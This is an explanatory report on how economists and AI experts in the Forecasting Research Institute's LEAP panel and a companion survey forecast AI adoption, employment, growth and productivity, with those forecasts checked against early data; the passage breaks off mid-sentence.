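# How economists on the LEAP panel forecast AI diffusion and economic impact

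## The LEAP panel, its economists and how they forecast

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey in which economists, computer scientists, artificial intelligence (AI) industry staff and policy researchers give numerical forecasts of how capable AI will become, how widely people will use it, and how it will affect growth and employment. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an organization that studies forecasting, launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and the donor Craig Falls helped fund it. FRI also asks the same questions of members of the US public and of superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments.

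Many people made predictions about AI and the economy in 2025, but few made predictions that anyone could check. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of whole classes of jobs going away, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expected a small gain in productivity. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) gives five reasons earlier surveys were weak. Most polled only authors from machine-learning conferences, and the people who replied may have differed from those who did not. One-time surveys cannot show how people's views change. Loose wording lets people with opposite views both claim to have been right. Nobody can grade a forecast for 2040 today. Busy respondents who earn the same whatever they write have little reason to work out their honest best guess. To address these problems, FRI surveyed the same people repeatedly, fixed in advance how it would settle each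 question, asked about both near and distant dates, and tied part of the reward to accuracy.

Each survey round, or wave, has five or six questions, and panelists explain their forecasts in writing. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey. Wave 1 included a question on how the number of white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs would change by 2028 and 2031, and Wave 3 included one on the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) planned a wave a month, but the pace has been a little slower. Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and was the first to repeat an earlier question, on AI's impact on society by 2040. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters had answered both Wave 1 and Wave 8. Wave 9, the subject of FRI's *Forecasting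 Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes and cybercrime.

### Who the economists are

FRI wanted economists whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It searched RePEc, a database of economics publications, for work on technological change that mentioned AI in the title, keywords or abstract. It ranked the authors by citations per year and invited those in the top 300 who had public contact details. A broader search, covering innovation and economic growth, added 57 more. FRI then dropped anyone who both had fewer than 400 citations and worked outside a top-50 institution, which left 323 names. Another 60 came from the US Economic Experts Panel, a group of prominent economists from all fields whom the Clark Center polls on policy questions. To find more respondents, FRI later invited people who had spoken at or attended events on the economics of AI, including those held by the National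 Bureau of Economic Research, the Brookings Institution, several regional Federal Reserve banks and OpenAI.

The initial list held 391 economists and the expanded list 773, of whom 66 completed at least one survey. Murphy and colleagues also give the number of economists as 68. The count of 66 classifies people by the list on which FRI found them, while the count of 68 uses the affiliation they reported when they enrolled. Under the second method, a computer scientist by publication record who now works at an AI company counts as industry. Reclassification doesn't fully explain the difference between the two tables, because it would leave the total number of experts unchanged, and the tables add up to 280 and 339. Colleagues whom panelists recommended may account for some of the gap.

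Of the 68 economists, 54 (79%) are professors and 30 (44%) work at top-50 economics institutions. Their median citation count is 2,200. Apart from the Clark Center group, most of the people on FRI's lists were there because they had written or spoken about AI, technology or growth. The 68 economists' median forecast is therefore a fair guide to what economists close to the subject think, but less so to what the profession as a whole thinks.

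### How a forecast gets its score

For most quantities, FRI asks forecasters for several points on a range, known as quantiles. A forecaster's 50th percentile is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. A 90th percentile of 5% for economic growth means that the forecaster sees a 10% chance of growth above 5%. FRI asked for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles in early waves, and for the 10th, 50th and 90th in the economic questions of February 2026. "The median economist expects" refers to the middle value when the economists' 50th percentiles are ranked.

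The distance between one person's 10th and 90th percentiles measures that person's uncertainty. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of a group's forecasts, measures how much the members disagree. These are separate measures, so a panel of economists could all be very unsure and still agree perfectly.

Before anyone answers, FRI publishes resolution criteria that state which source will settle the question and what happens if that source disappears. FRI will use US Bureau of Labor Statistics data to settle the jobs question. For the question on assisted work hours, it will use a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar study that an expert panel selects. Even so, FRI threw out a Wave 3 question on AI in schools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

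Experts receive $166.67 per survey, and FRI adds prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. It grades yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose an economist thinks an event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% gives a score of 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.01 or 0.81, for an expected score of 0.25. Any report above or below 70% worsens the expected score. The scoring rule for quantiles also rewards honest forecasts. At the 75th percentile, for example, the penalty per point is three times as large for a forecast that is too low as for one that is too high, which encourages people to place it where they see a one-in-four chance of a larger value.

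These incentives have two weaknesses. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the very best forecasters can tempt people to give extreme answers, because only an unusual forecast wins outright. And a score that won't arrive until 2031, let alone 2050, gives forecasters little incentive today.

### What the economic questions measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period, and real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. The growth forecasts concern the average yearly change in US real GDP over two five-year periods, from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030 and from 2045 to 2050. Small differences in yearly growth add up, so an economy growing 3.5% a year is 19% larger after five years, compared with 13% for one growing 2.5% a year.

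Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that increases in labor and capital do not explain. For example, a firm's TFP rises if it produces more with the same staff and machines, but not if it doubles its output by doubling both. Economists look for the effect of a new technology in TFP growth because it excludes gains that come only from using more labor and capital.

The labor force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, where adults are people aged 16 and over who are not in the military, prisons or similar institutions. Those working or looking for work make up the labor force, and the unemployment rate is the share of them without a job. Someone who loses a job and stops searching lowers the participation rate but no longer counts as unemployed, so a lasting loss of work to machines could show up mostly in participation.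 Retirement also lowers participation, so the rate will fall in an aging country even if AI has no effect.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Any forecast of AI's economic effect combines a guess about the technology with a guess about its consequences. To separate the two, FRI wrote three scenarios describing what AI can do by the end of 2030 and asked for conditional forecasts, each assuming that one scenario comes true. An unconditional forecast assumes no scenario and takes everything into account.

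In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student and complete about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, but no car can drive itself everywhere.

In the moderate scenario, AI is a collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, a company could replace nearly all of its customer service staff, and robotaxis can go wherever a human driver can.

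In the rapid-progress scenario, AI competes with the best human minds and can surpass them. No freelance programmer, paralegal or call-center worker outperforms it. Autonomous AI researchers do years of work in months or days, and household robots can wash dishes and fix plumbing.

A capability counts only if some system can deliver it about as reliably as a professional, at a computing cost no higher than that professional's 2025 salary. The system does not have to be in use. The instructions to panelists state that the scenarios concern "the development of AI capabilities, not adoption", and mention regulation, social norms and slow integration as reasons why the two might differ. Each economist therefore has to judge diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use by firms, workers and households. An economist who forecasts modest growth in the rapid scenario may accept the capabilities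 it describes but expect companies and regulators to move slowly.

The scenarios describe the world at the end of 2030, but the nearer growth forecast is an average over the five years ending at the start of 2030. A breakthrough in mid-2030 would satisfy the rapid scenario without affecting that growth figure. Forecasts for 2050 do not have this problem.

FRI has also asked for different quantities in its scenario questions. In Wave 1, it asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match. In the separate survey described next, it asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most popular pick. An economist who is sure that 30% of a future panel will choose "rapid" and 50% "moderate" would answer 30% for "rapid" on the first question and zero on the second.

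### The companion survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, FRI ran a much longer survey devoted to the economy, with its own sample (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). The team contacted 4,866 experts. Ninety economists completed the survey, and 69 remained after the team checked that respondents met its criteria. Of these, 43 work on growth and technology, 24 work on AI, and two came from a list of especially well-known economists. The other groups were 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

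The experts spent about eight hours on this companion survey on average, far longer than a LEAP wave takes. They earned $100 an hour for between five and ten hours, and ten $500 prizes went to the best explanations. LEAP gives prizes for accuracy as well, but this survey did not. Karger and colleagues checked for contradictions, such as an unconditional forecast outside the range of the same person's conditional ones, and invited people to revise their forecasts. The revisions changed the group results little.

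From 9 February to 2 March 2026, FRI gave the LEAP panel a shortened version of the questionnaire. In this wave, 54 economists, 126 AI experts (industry and policy professionals together) and 51 computer scientists took part. The shortened version left out productivity and unemployment, so all the economists' forecasts of those two come from the companion survey.

| Question | LEAP | Companion survey |
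|---|---|---|
| AI scenario for 2030 | Wave 1 and February 2026 | Yes |
| GDP growth | February 2026 | Yes |
| Labor force participation | February 2026 | Yes |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% | February 2026 | Yes |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | Wave 3 | Yes |
| Jobs by type | Wave 1, change in number of jobs in 16 occupations | Yes, as shares of the labor force |
| Labor productivity and TFP | Not in the February 2026 wave | Yes |
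| Unemployment | Not in the February 2026 wave | Yes |

### Who did not answer

Most of the people FRI approached declined or did not reply. The 66 economists in LEAP's count are 8.5% of the 773 on the expanded list. In the companion survey, 147 of 4,866 experts (3%) finished. If economists who find AI exciting are more willing to take part, the forecasts will be skewed toward their views.

FRI gives more weight to underrepresented respondents and less to overrepresented ones, so that the sample matches the invitation list on traits such as age, experience and continent. In LEAP, 28% of expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Reducing their weight made no meaningful difference to the results, which is somewhat reassuring. But the weighting targets are for all the experts, not the economists specifically,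 and weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as enthusiasm.

The companion survey shows that weighting can change the results. Its respondents were younger, less cited and more European than the economists invited. Of the respondents, 26% had more than 20 years of experience, against 57% of the sampling frame. Adjusting for experience and continent barely changed the growth forecasts for 2030, but it lowered the economists' median forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress from 58% to 55%, a large shift to result from the choice of weights.

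Experts also drop out of LEAP, and completions fell by 23% between the first and second waves. The number of economists has been steadier since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 60, one fewer took part in the third wave, and 54 answered in February 2026.

A median of 54 forecasts is imprecise. Even if the respondents were a perfect random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run from about the 20th to the 35th forecast, ranked by size. Gaps of a few tenths of a point between economists and AI experts can easily be noise, and a finding of no significant difference may only mean that the groups were too small to reveal one. Agreement between LEAP and the companion survey adds some confidence, but less than agreement between two unrelated studies would, because FRI designed both and found economists for them through much the same citation rankings,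 conference lists and Clark Center panel.

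## Forecasts of AI use at work and of jobs, checked against the data so far

Researchers already measure how much people use AI at work and how employment is changing in the jobs most exposed to AI. LEAP asked about both in 2025, so these are the first of its economic forecasts that researchers can check against data. It is too early to check growth forecasts for 2030.

### Work hours assisted by AI

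Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert in Wave 3 expected generative AI to assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, as measured by surveys of workers. For 2030, the median 25th percentile was 9% and the median 75th percentile was 28%, so the typical expert saw a three-in-four chance that the share would be at least 9%. Central forecasts for 2030 also varied among experts, with a quarter below 9%, a quarter above 30% and a tenth above 40%.

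Those figures pool forecasts from all four professions. The paper presents the economists' own medians only in charts and online tables. The companion survey reports economists separately, and their median for 2030 was 10.1%, a little over half the LEAP figure.

| Group and assumption | Median forecast of assisted work hours in 2030 | Current level shown to forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, all experts | 18% | 2% |
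| LEAP, general public | 10% | 2% |
| Companion survey, economists, unconditional | 10.1% | 3.35% |
| Companion survey, economists, slow scenario | 8.0% | 3.35% |
| Companion survey, economists, moderate scenario | 12.9% | 3.35% |
| Companion survey, economists, rapid scenario | 24.2% | 3.35% |

The two surveys gave respondents different figures for the current level. LEAP panelists saw 2%, from an early version of the St. Louis Fed study, while respondents to the companion survey saw 3.35%, the midpoint of a later range of 1.3% to 5.4%. The study's researchers have since revised the range for November 2024 to 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. LEAP's experts forecast a ninefold increase from the 2% they saw, but the increase is a little over fourfold from the revised midpoint. Their forecast of 4% for 2025 was below the revised midpoint for November 2024.

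A low baseline may have lowered LEAP's forecasts, but it can't explain why the economists in the companion survey gave even lower ones, because they saw the higher baseline. The difference could come from their profession, from who agreed to take part, or from the eight hours they spent on the questionnaire. The two medians alone therefore don't show that economists expect less AI use than technologists do.

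In Karger and colleagues' scenarios, the economists' forecast of AI use at work triples from slow to rapid progress, so they expect better AI to lead to more use. But even in the rapid scenario, where no freelance programmer or paralegal can outperform AI, they expect only about a quarter of work hours in 2030 to involve generative AI. They expect most of the growth in use to come later, with a median forecast of 40% of hours by 2050, or 62% under rapid progress.

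The measure becomes harder to interpret as AI improves. One LEAP panelist described a legal brief that takes five hours to write by hand and 30 minutes with AI, and asked which counts as assisted time. If AI takes over an accountant's whole job, the assisted hours from that job fall to zero. A low figure in 2030 could therefore mean that few people use AI, or that AI does a lot of work on its own.

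### What surveys of workers have measured

The St. Louis Fed figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming first asked about generative AI in August 2024 and have repeated the survey every quarter since (*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, 2025). In the original paper, Bick and Blandin reported that 23% of employed respondents had used generative AI for work in the previous week and that 9% used it every working day. Generative AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer did, counting from each technology's first mass-market product.

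The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* shows that weekly use at work has since grown from 28.2% of employed adults in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the time workers believe they saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all work hours.

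Both 2030 forecasts are still plausible given these data. If assisted hours keep rising by the same number of percentage points each year, they will reach about 12% by the middle of 2030, close to the forecast from the companion survey's economists. If they keep growing by about 30% a year, they will reach between 17% and 20%, in line with LEAP's median expert forecast. Less than two years of data is too little to tell the two paths apart. The 2027 result won't help much either, because the first path leads to just under 8% by the middle of that year and the second to just over 8%. LEAP's median forecast for 2027 was 8%.

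The level is also less certain than the trend. The 4.1% is the middle of a range five percentage points wide, which is more than twice the increase since 2024. For the third quarter of 2024, the current series shows weekly use of 28.2%, while the original paper reported 23% from a survey that quarter. LEAP is due to resolve its question using a future edition of this research, so a change in method could shift the answer by as much as a year or two of real growth would.

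The survey also cannot establish how AI affects output or jobs. It records what workers say about their own use, and the time they report saving amounts to about a third of the hours in which they used AI. How they use the saved time is unknown. Fortune (2025) points out that employees have a reason not to disclose it, because those who finish early are usually given more work. Saved time that workers spend on longer breaks benefits them but adds nothing to GDP.

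### The missing question about firms

LEAP's first three waves included no question about what share of companies will use AI. The closest question, in Wave 3, had panelists predict what share of their colleagues would say in 2030 that each of nine barriers had significantly slowed adoption. The median expert gave the highest figure, 40%, to both unreliable AI and the difficulty of fitting it into existing workflows. Wave 4 included questions about companies, but those described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concern the valuations and hiring of technology firms, not how many businesses in the wider economy use AI. The topics that the institute lists for more recent waves, up to June 2026, don't include firm adoption either.

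The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, but its results can't measure AI-assisted work hours, because a company with one user counts the same as a company where everybody uses AI all day. Adoption also doesn't guarantee a return. Fortune cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which only 25% of AI projects had delivered the promised return.

### Whether economists differ from the other experts

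Murphy and colleagues looked for differences between professions in the LEAP forecasts. Economists' popular reputation for skepticism would suggest that they consistently forecast slower AI progress than computer scientists and industry staff. The study compared all six pairs of four professions on the 68 forecasts where one direction clearly means faster AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level.

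At that level, a test gives a significant result one time in 20 even when two groups don't differ, so chance alone would produce about 20 significant results in 408 tests. Murphy and colleagues regard 32 as similar to what chance would give. If the tests were independent, 32 would be hard to attribute to chance, which would produce that many or more less than 2% of the time. But the tests overlap heavily. The same economists appear in half of them, and a person who expects fast progress by 2027 usually expects it by 2030 too. A few unusually optimistic computer scientists could therefore produce a cluster of significant results. The excess over 20 is weak evidence of real differences, and no evidence that the professions agree.

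Small groups make real gaps easy to miss. In Wave 2, the Forecasting Research Institute had answers from 60 economists, 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry and 97 in policy research. If economists and industry staff truly differed by five percentage points in their forecasts of assisted work hours for 2030, a standard test on two groups of about 60 would miss the gap more than half the time, because the experts' answers to that question vary so widely. It would rarely miss a gap of ten points. The comparisons are therefore evidence against a large and general split between economists and technologists, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

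They also combine forecasts about work with forecasts about mathematics benchmarks and driverless taxis, so a real disagreement on one economic question could go unnoticed among dozens of results on other topics. All 408 come from the first three waves, before FRI asked the panel about economic growth.

### White-collar, blue-collar and service jobs

The median expert in Wave 1 expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030. Continuing the earlier trend would have meant 6.8% growth, so the forecast implies white-collar employment about 4.5% below that trend. The experts generally expected no significant losses in blue-collar and service work by the end of 2027 or 2030.

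The median forecast of 2% growth implies weak hiring, which is much milder than the disappearance of whole classes of jobs. The experts again disagreed widely. A quarter expected white-collar jobs to grow by more than 5%, and another quarter expected them to shrink by more than 4%. They disagree partly about demand. If AI halves the labor needed to write a program, the number of programmers holds steady only if customers buy twice as many programs. Optimists think that cheaper services and new kinds of work will make up the difference. One pessimist doubted that demand for software could ever grow enough to offset a 1,000-fold drop in the number of engineers needed to produce it.

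These forecasts again combine the four professions. The companion survey reports economists' forecasts separately, as shares of the labor force. The median economist expected the white-collar share to rise from 20.4% in 2025 to 21.0% in 2030, the care and service share to rise from 46% to 48%, and the blue-collar share to fall from about 13% to 12.5%. White-collar jobs would then grow about 3% relative to the labor force. Unless the labor force shrinks, that is slightly better for office workers than the 2% growth forecast in LEAP, although the two surveys don't define the categories identically.

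Under rapid AI progress, economists expected the white-collar share of the labor force to stall, at 20% in 2050. AI experts forecast 18% and superforecasters 16%. The economists expected the largest changes in care and service work, which would rise to 57%, and blue-collar work, which would fall to 8%.

The two surveys are hardest to reconcile on manual work. In their written explanations, LEAP panelists broadly agreed that blue-collar jobs would resist automation best, because machines still perform poorly at physical tasks in unpredictable places. But when Karger and colleagues had economists rank occupations by expected job growth from 2025 to 2030, a majority placed most blue-collar occupations among those that would lose jobs. The economists were most optimistic about personal care, personal services, health professionals and the armed forces, and most pessimistic about clerks, machine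 operators and assembly workers.

AI may have little to do with that ranking. It barely changed when economists assumed rapid AI progress, and it was unrelated to a widely used measure of how far language models could speed up each occupation's tasks. Economists may have been thinking mainly of an aging population and the long decline of factory work. If so, a LEAP panelist who calls blue-collar jobs safe from AI and an economist who expects fewer of them could both be right. However, each economist ranked only 10 of the 43 occupation groups, so the sample for each group was small, about 16 economists on average.

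### Early evidence on employment

The most striking sign of job losses so far is among young workers. Karger and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI became widely available. Older workers and less exposed fields saw limited effects. Such a decline could easily go unnoticed in national totals. If workers of that age held one in ten jobs in an occupation, a 13% drop in their employment would cut the occupation's total by only 1.3%.

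Comparing exposed occupations with others shows where employment fell, but it doesn't prove that AI was responsible. Pay in the exposed jobs rose, which adds to the doubt. Employment and wages normally both fall when employers want fewer workers, but wages rise when employment falls because fewer people want the jobs. Murphy and colleagues suggest that fewer people may have wanted these jobs. Karger and colleagues instead favor the explanation that employers now want fewer but more experienced workers. Average pay can then rise because junior workers, who earn the least, are no longer counted in it.

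Danish data allow a better test of whether AI is destroying entry-level jobs, because they show which firms adopted generative AI. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in employment among early-career workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether the employer had adopted it. This is evidence against AI as the main cause, at least in Denmark, because losses caused by AI should be concentrated in the firms that adopted it. AI could still have contributed, since employees can use chatbots that their employer never introduced, and a firm without AI can lose business to one that has it.

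The same two economists found no significant change in earnings or hours among about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, as reported in TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*. They also found no effect on total employment or wage bills at the workers' firms. The press reported these findings in May 2025. In the United States, the share of work hours assisted by AI has risen by about half since late 2024, so a study of today's workplaces could find something different.

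Karger and colleagues also cite two studies of the broader economy. Gimbel and colleagues found in 2025 that the mix of occupations by AI exposure had remained broadly stable. Davis reported in 2026 that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. These findings roughly match the median LEAP expert's forecast of slower growth, but no collapse, in white-collar employment. However, neither study separates AI's effect from other causes.

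LEAP's own jobs question will have the same problem. It will be resolved using official statistics on the number of white-collar jobs at the end of 2030, but if growth is 2% instead of 6.8%, the cause could be AI, a recession or lower immigration. Separating these causes will require records like Denmark's, which link workers to employers and show which employers adopted AI.

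## Forecasts of growth, productivity and employment, compared with those of AI experts

In February 2026, the median economist and the median AI expert on the LEAP panel both forecast US growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030. Their forecasts differed when they were asked to assume rapid AI progress, and the gap was wider for 2050 than for 2030. Karger and colleagues published the results in an appendix to the companion survey, with computer scientists as a separate group. The table shows each group's median, with the interquartile range in parentheses. Growth figures are five-year averages.

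| LEAP, February 2026 | Economists (54) | AI experts (126) | Computer scientists (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rapid scenario | 20% (10–30) | 23% (12–30) | 15% (10–25) |
| GDP growth to 2030, unconditional | 2.5% (2.3–3.0) | 2.5% (2.1–3.2) | 3.0% (2.4–4.0) |
| GDP growth to 2030, if rapid | 3.0% (2.8–4.8) | 4.0% (3.0–6.0) | 5.0% (3.5–9.3) |
| GDP growth to 2050, unconditional | 3.0% (2.2–3.4) | 3.0% (2.5–5.0) | 3.0% (2.2–5.0) |
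| GDP growth to 2050, if rapid | 4.0% (3.1–5.6) | 6.0% (3.7–11.1) | 5.5% (3.8–10.0) |
| Participation in 2030, if rapid | 59.7% (55.0–61.0) | 59.0% (54.7–62.0) | 57.4% (45.0–61.7) |
| Participation in 2050, if rapid | 55% (47–60) | 52% (44–60) | 50% (30–57) |

### How likely rapid progress is

The economists on the panel thought rapid progress about as likely as the AI experts did, and slightly more likely than the computer scientists did. All three groups thought the moderate scenario most likely, with median probabilities between 50% and 55%.

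Economists in the companion survey gave rapid progress a lower probability, with a median of 10% and an average of 14%, raised by a minority who gave much larger numbers. AI experts in that survey were also more cautious than those in LEAP, with a median of 15%. Karger and colleagues suggest that differences in the samples or the timing may explain this. LEAP asked everyone in February and early March 2026, while the companion survey had been collecting answers since October. The general public gave almost the same median in both surveys, 19% and 20%, so a difference in wording is a less likely cause.

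The companion paper also gives slightly different figures for the same forecast, because its main results weight the economists to resemble the people invited to the survey. For example, the median economist's probability of slow progress is 38.3% in the main results and 39.9% in the comparison with LEAP.

### Economic growth

An economy that grows 3.0% a year instead of 2.5% is about 2.5% larger after five years (1.03⁵ ÷ 1.025⁵ ≈ 1.025). At 4.0% a year it is about 7.5% larger, and at 5.0% about 13% larger. The median economist expects rapid AI progress to add roughly 2.5% to the size of the economy by 2030, and the median AI expert expects it to add roughly 7.5%.

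The two groups' forecasts overlap so much that someone's profession doesn't predict their individual forecast well. Under rapid progress, a quarter of the economists forecast growth of at least 4.8% up to 2030, which is above the AI experts' median, and a quarter of the AI experts forecast 3.0% or less, which is no higher than the economists' median.

The gap between economists' and AI experts' forecasts is more consistent across LEAP and the companion survey for 2050 than for 2030. Under rapid progress, the companion survey's economists forecast 2030 growth of 3.3% and its AI experts 3.7%, a gap of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 in LEAP. For 2050, they forecast 3.5% and 5.3%, a gap of 1.8 points, close to LEAP's 2.0. The 2030 question is also a weak test of what people think very capable AI would do, because its growth period ends a year before the date the scenarios describe.

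The gap for 2050 is large, since an economy growing 4% a year doubles in about 18 years and one growing 6% doubles in about 12. US growth averaged 4.06% from 1951 to 1973, so the median economist expects rapid AI progress to bring back roughly the growth of the postwar boom. Growth per person would be faster than it was then, because the population now grows more slowly. The median AI expert expects much faster growth than during that boom, and sees a one-in-ten chance of growth above 10.1%. Economists see the same chance of growth above 7.1%.

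Some economists who are enthusiastic about AI expect faster growth than the panel's median forecast. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) regard 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in that time.

The matching unconditional growth forecasts may also hide some disagreement. Weighting each group's scenario forecasts for 2030 by the probabilities that group gave produces an average of about 2.7% for economists and 3.1% for AI experts, although both groups said 2.5% when asked directly. For 2050, the same calculation gives 3.3% and 3.9%, although both groups said 3.0%. This check is rough because the medians for different questions can come from different people, and a modest chance of very high growth barely moves a 50th percentile. But an AI expert who says 2.5% may well expect a somewhat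 larger economy, on average, than an economist who gives the same number.

### How the growth forecasts compare with official ones

Growth of 2.5% is close to the 2.4% a year at which the US economy grew from 2021 to 2025, but it is higher than most official and private forecasters expect. Karger and colleagues compared their economists' median forecast, also 2.5%, with nine other forecasts for 2025–2029, including those of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the International Monetary Fund and Goldman Sachs. Eight of the nine were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's was 2.8%. For 2045–2049, the economists' median was again 2.5%, while the two available comparison forecasts were 1.3% and 1.6%.

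AI probably accounts for part of the difference. When the companion survey's economists assumed slow AI progress, their median for 2030 fell to 2.0%, in line with the official forecasts. The economists on the LEAP panel still expected 2.3% in that case, so some of them may simply be more optimistic about the economy. The comparison is also imperfect because a few of the nine forecasts are for potential GDP (what the economy could produce at normal levels of employment) rather than actual GDP.

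If growth changes steadily between the two forecast periods, the companion survey's forecasts imply that US real GDP would reach $54.7 trillion by 2050 under rapid progress, compared with $43.7 trillion under the unconditional forecast. That 25% difference is about as large as the growth of the US economy since 2016.

### Productivity

The forecasts in the next table all come from the companion survey. Labor productivity is output per hour of work.

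| Companion survey, medians for 2030 | Level in 2025 | Economists | Economists, if rapid | AI experts | AI experts, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Labor productivity growth | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Unemployment rate, ages 20–24 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% | 9.2% | 14.0% |

The economists expected TFP growth to rise by about 0.2 percentage points by 2030 and 0.5 points by 2050. The spread of computers and the internet added roughly 0.65 points a year in the late 1990s. Karger and colleagues describe the expected gain by 2030 as about half that, but it is closer to a third when measured from the 2025 level of 0.97%. The CBO expects lower TFP growth, averaging 0.82% from 2025 to 2029.

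Published estimates of AI's effect on TFP vary far more than these medians. Among those that Karger and colleagues review, Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, while Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. The median economist forecast a gain of 0.2 points, which is nearer the low end. Under rapid progress, the economists expected TFP growth to be about one point above its 2025 level, well within Aghion and Bunel's range.

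Economists and AI experts barely disagree about growth in total factor productivity (TFP), even under rapid progress, where their median forecasts are 2.0% and 1.9% a year. They differ more on growth in labor productivity, or output per hour, with medians of 3.2% and 4.0%. Setting aside changes in workers' skills, labor productivity growth equals TFP growth plus capital's share of income multiplied by the growth of capital per hour worked. Capital therefore contributes 1.2 percentage points in the economists' forecasts and 2.1 in the AI experts'. If capital receives about a third of national income, the amount of equipment, software and buildings per hour worked would grow by 3.6% a year under the economists' forecasts and 6.3% under the AI experts'.

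One reading is that AI experts expect much heavier investment in data centers and machines than economists do, but similar gains in how well the economy uses them. However, the two groups' confidence intervals for labor productivity overlap (2.6–4.0% for economists and 3.5–4.2% for AI experts), and forecasters may not have checked that their own answers were consistent.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve Board, report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that spending on data centers has climbed sharply, while AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent pickup in US productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Faster productivity growth before 2030 would therefore be weak evidence for the forecasts unless researchers could trace it to AI.

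### Participation and unemployment

GDP growth is roughly growth in output per hour plus growth in total hours worked. In the companion survey, the economists' unconditional median forecasts for 2030 are 2.5% for GDP growth and 2.0% for growth in output per hour, which implies that hours grow by about 0.5% a year. Under rapid progress, the medians are 3.3% and 3.2%, which implies that hours grow by only about 0.1%. Economists therefore expect rapid progress to raise output per hour by more than it raises output, because people would work less than they otherwise would.

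The forecasts of labor force participation fit this pattern. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025. Without assuming a scenario, LEAP's economists and computer scientists both expected 61.4% in 2030, and its AI experts expected 61.8%. All three groups expected 62.0% if AI progress is slow. If progress is rapid, their median forecasts fall below 60%, and the monthly rate has not been that low since the 1970s. The pandemic briefly pushed participation down from 63.3% to 60.1% in two months, but a decline caused by AI could last.

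Computer scientists were the most pessimistic group and the most divided. Under rapid progress, a quarter of them expected labor force participation of 45% or less in 2030, while another quarter expected at least 61.7%, almost unchanged from today. For 2050, a quarter expected 30% or less. In the companion survey, the economists' pooled probability forecasts gave about a 14% chance that participation would be under 45% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

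The economists forecast lower labor force participation than the CBO does. In the companion survey, their median forecast for 2050 was 58.3% when no scenario was specified and 59.2% under slow AI progress, while the CBO expects an average of 62.1% from 2046 to 2050. Most of the gap remains under slow progress, so the economists must either expect aging, lower immigration or other pressures to reduce participation more than the CBO does, or expect even modest AI progress to reduce it.

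Unemployment follows a similar pattern. The companion survey's economists expected the rate to rise from 4% to 5% by 2030. They gave the same 5% for slow and moderate AI progress, so they don't seem to attribute that rise to AI. Under rapid progress, they expected a further rise of one percentage point, and the AI experts expected about two. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median economist put the chance of a rate of about 10% in 2030 at one in ten, even if progress is rapid.

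Both groups expected young workers to suffer more than other workers, which may already be happening in the occupations most exposed to AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists forecast 11% unemployment among people aged 20 to 24, and AI experts forecast 14%.

### The estimate of 10 million lost jobs

The most striking number in the companion study is that rapid AI progress would cost about 10 million jobs by 2050. None of the respondents forecast this figure. Karger and colleagues derived it from the economists' participation forecasts:

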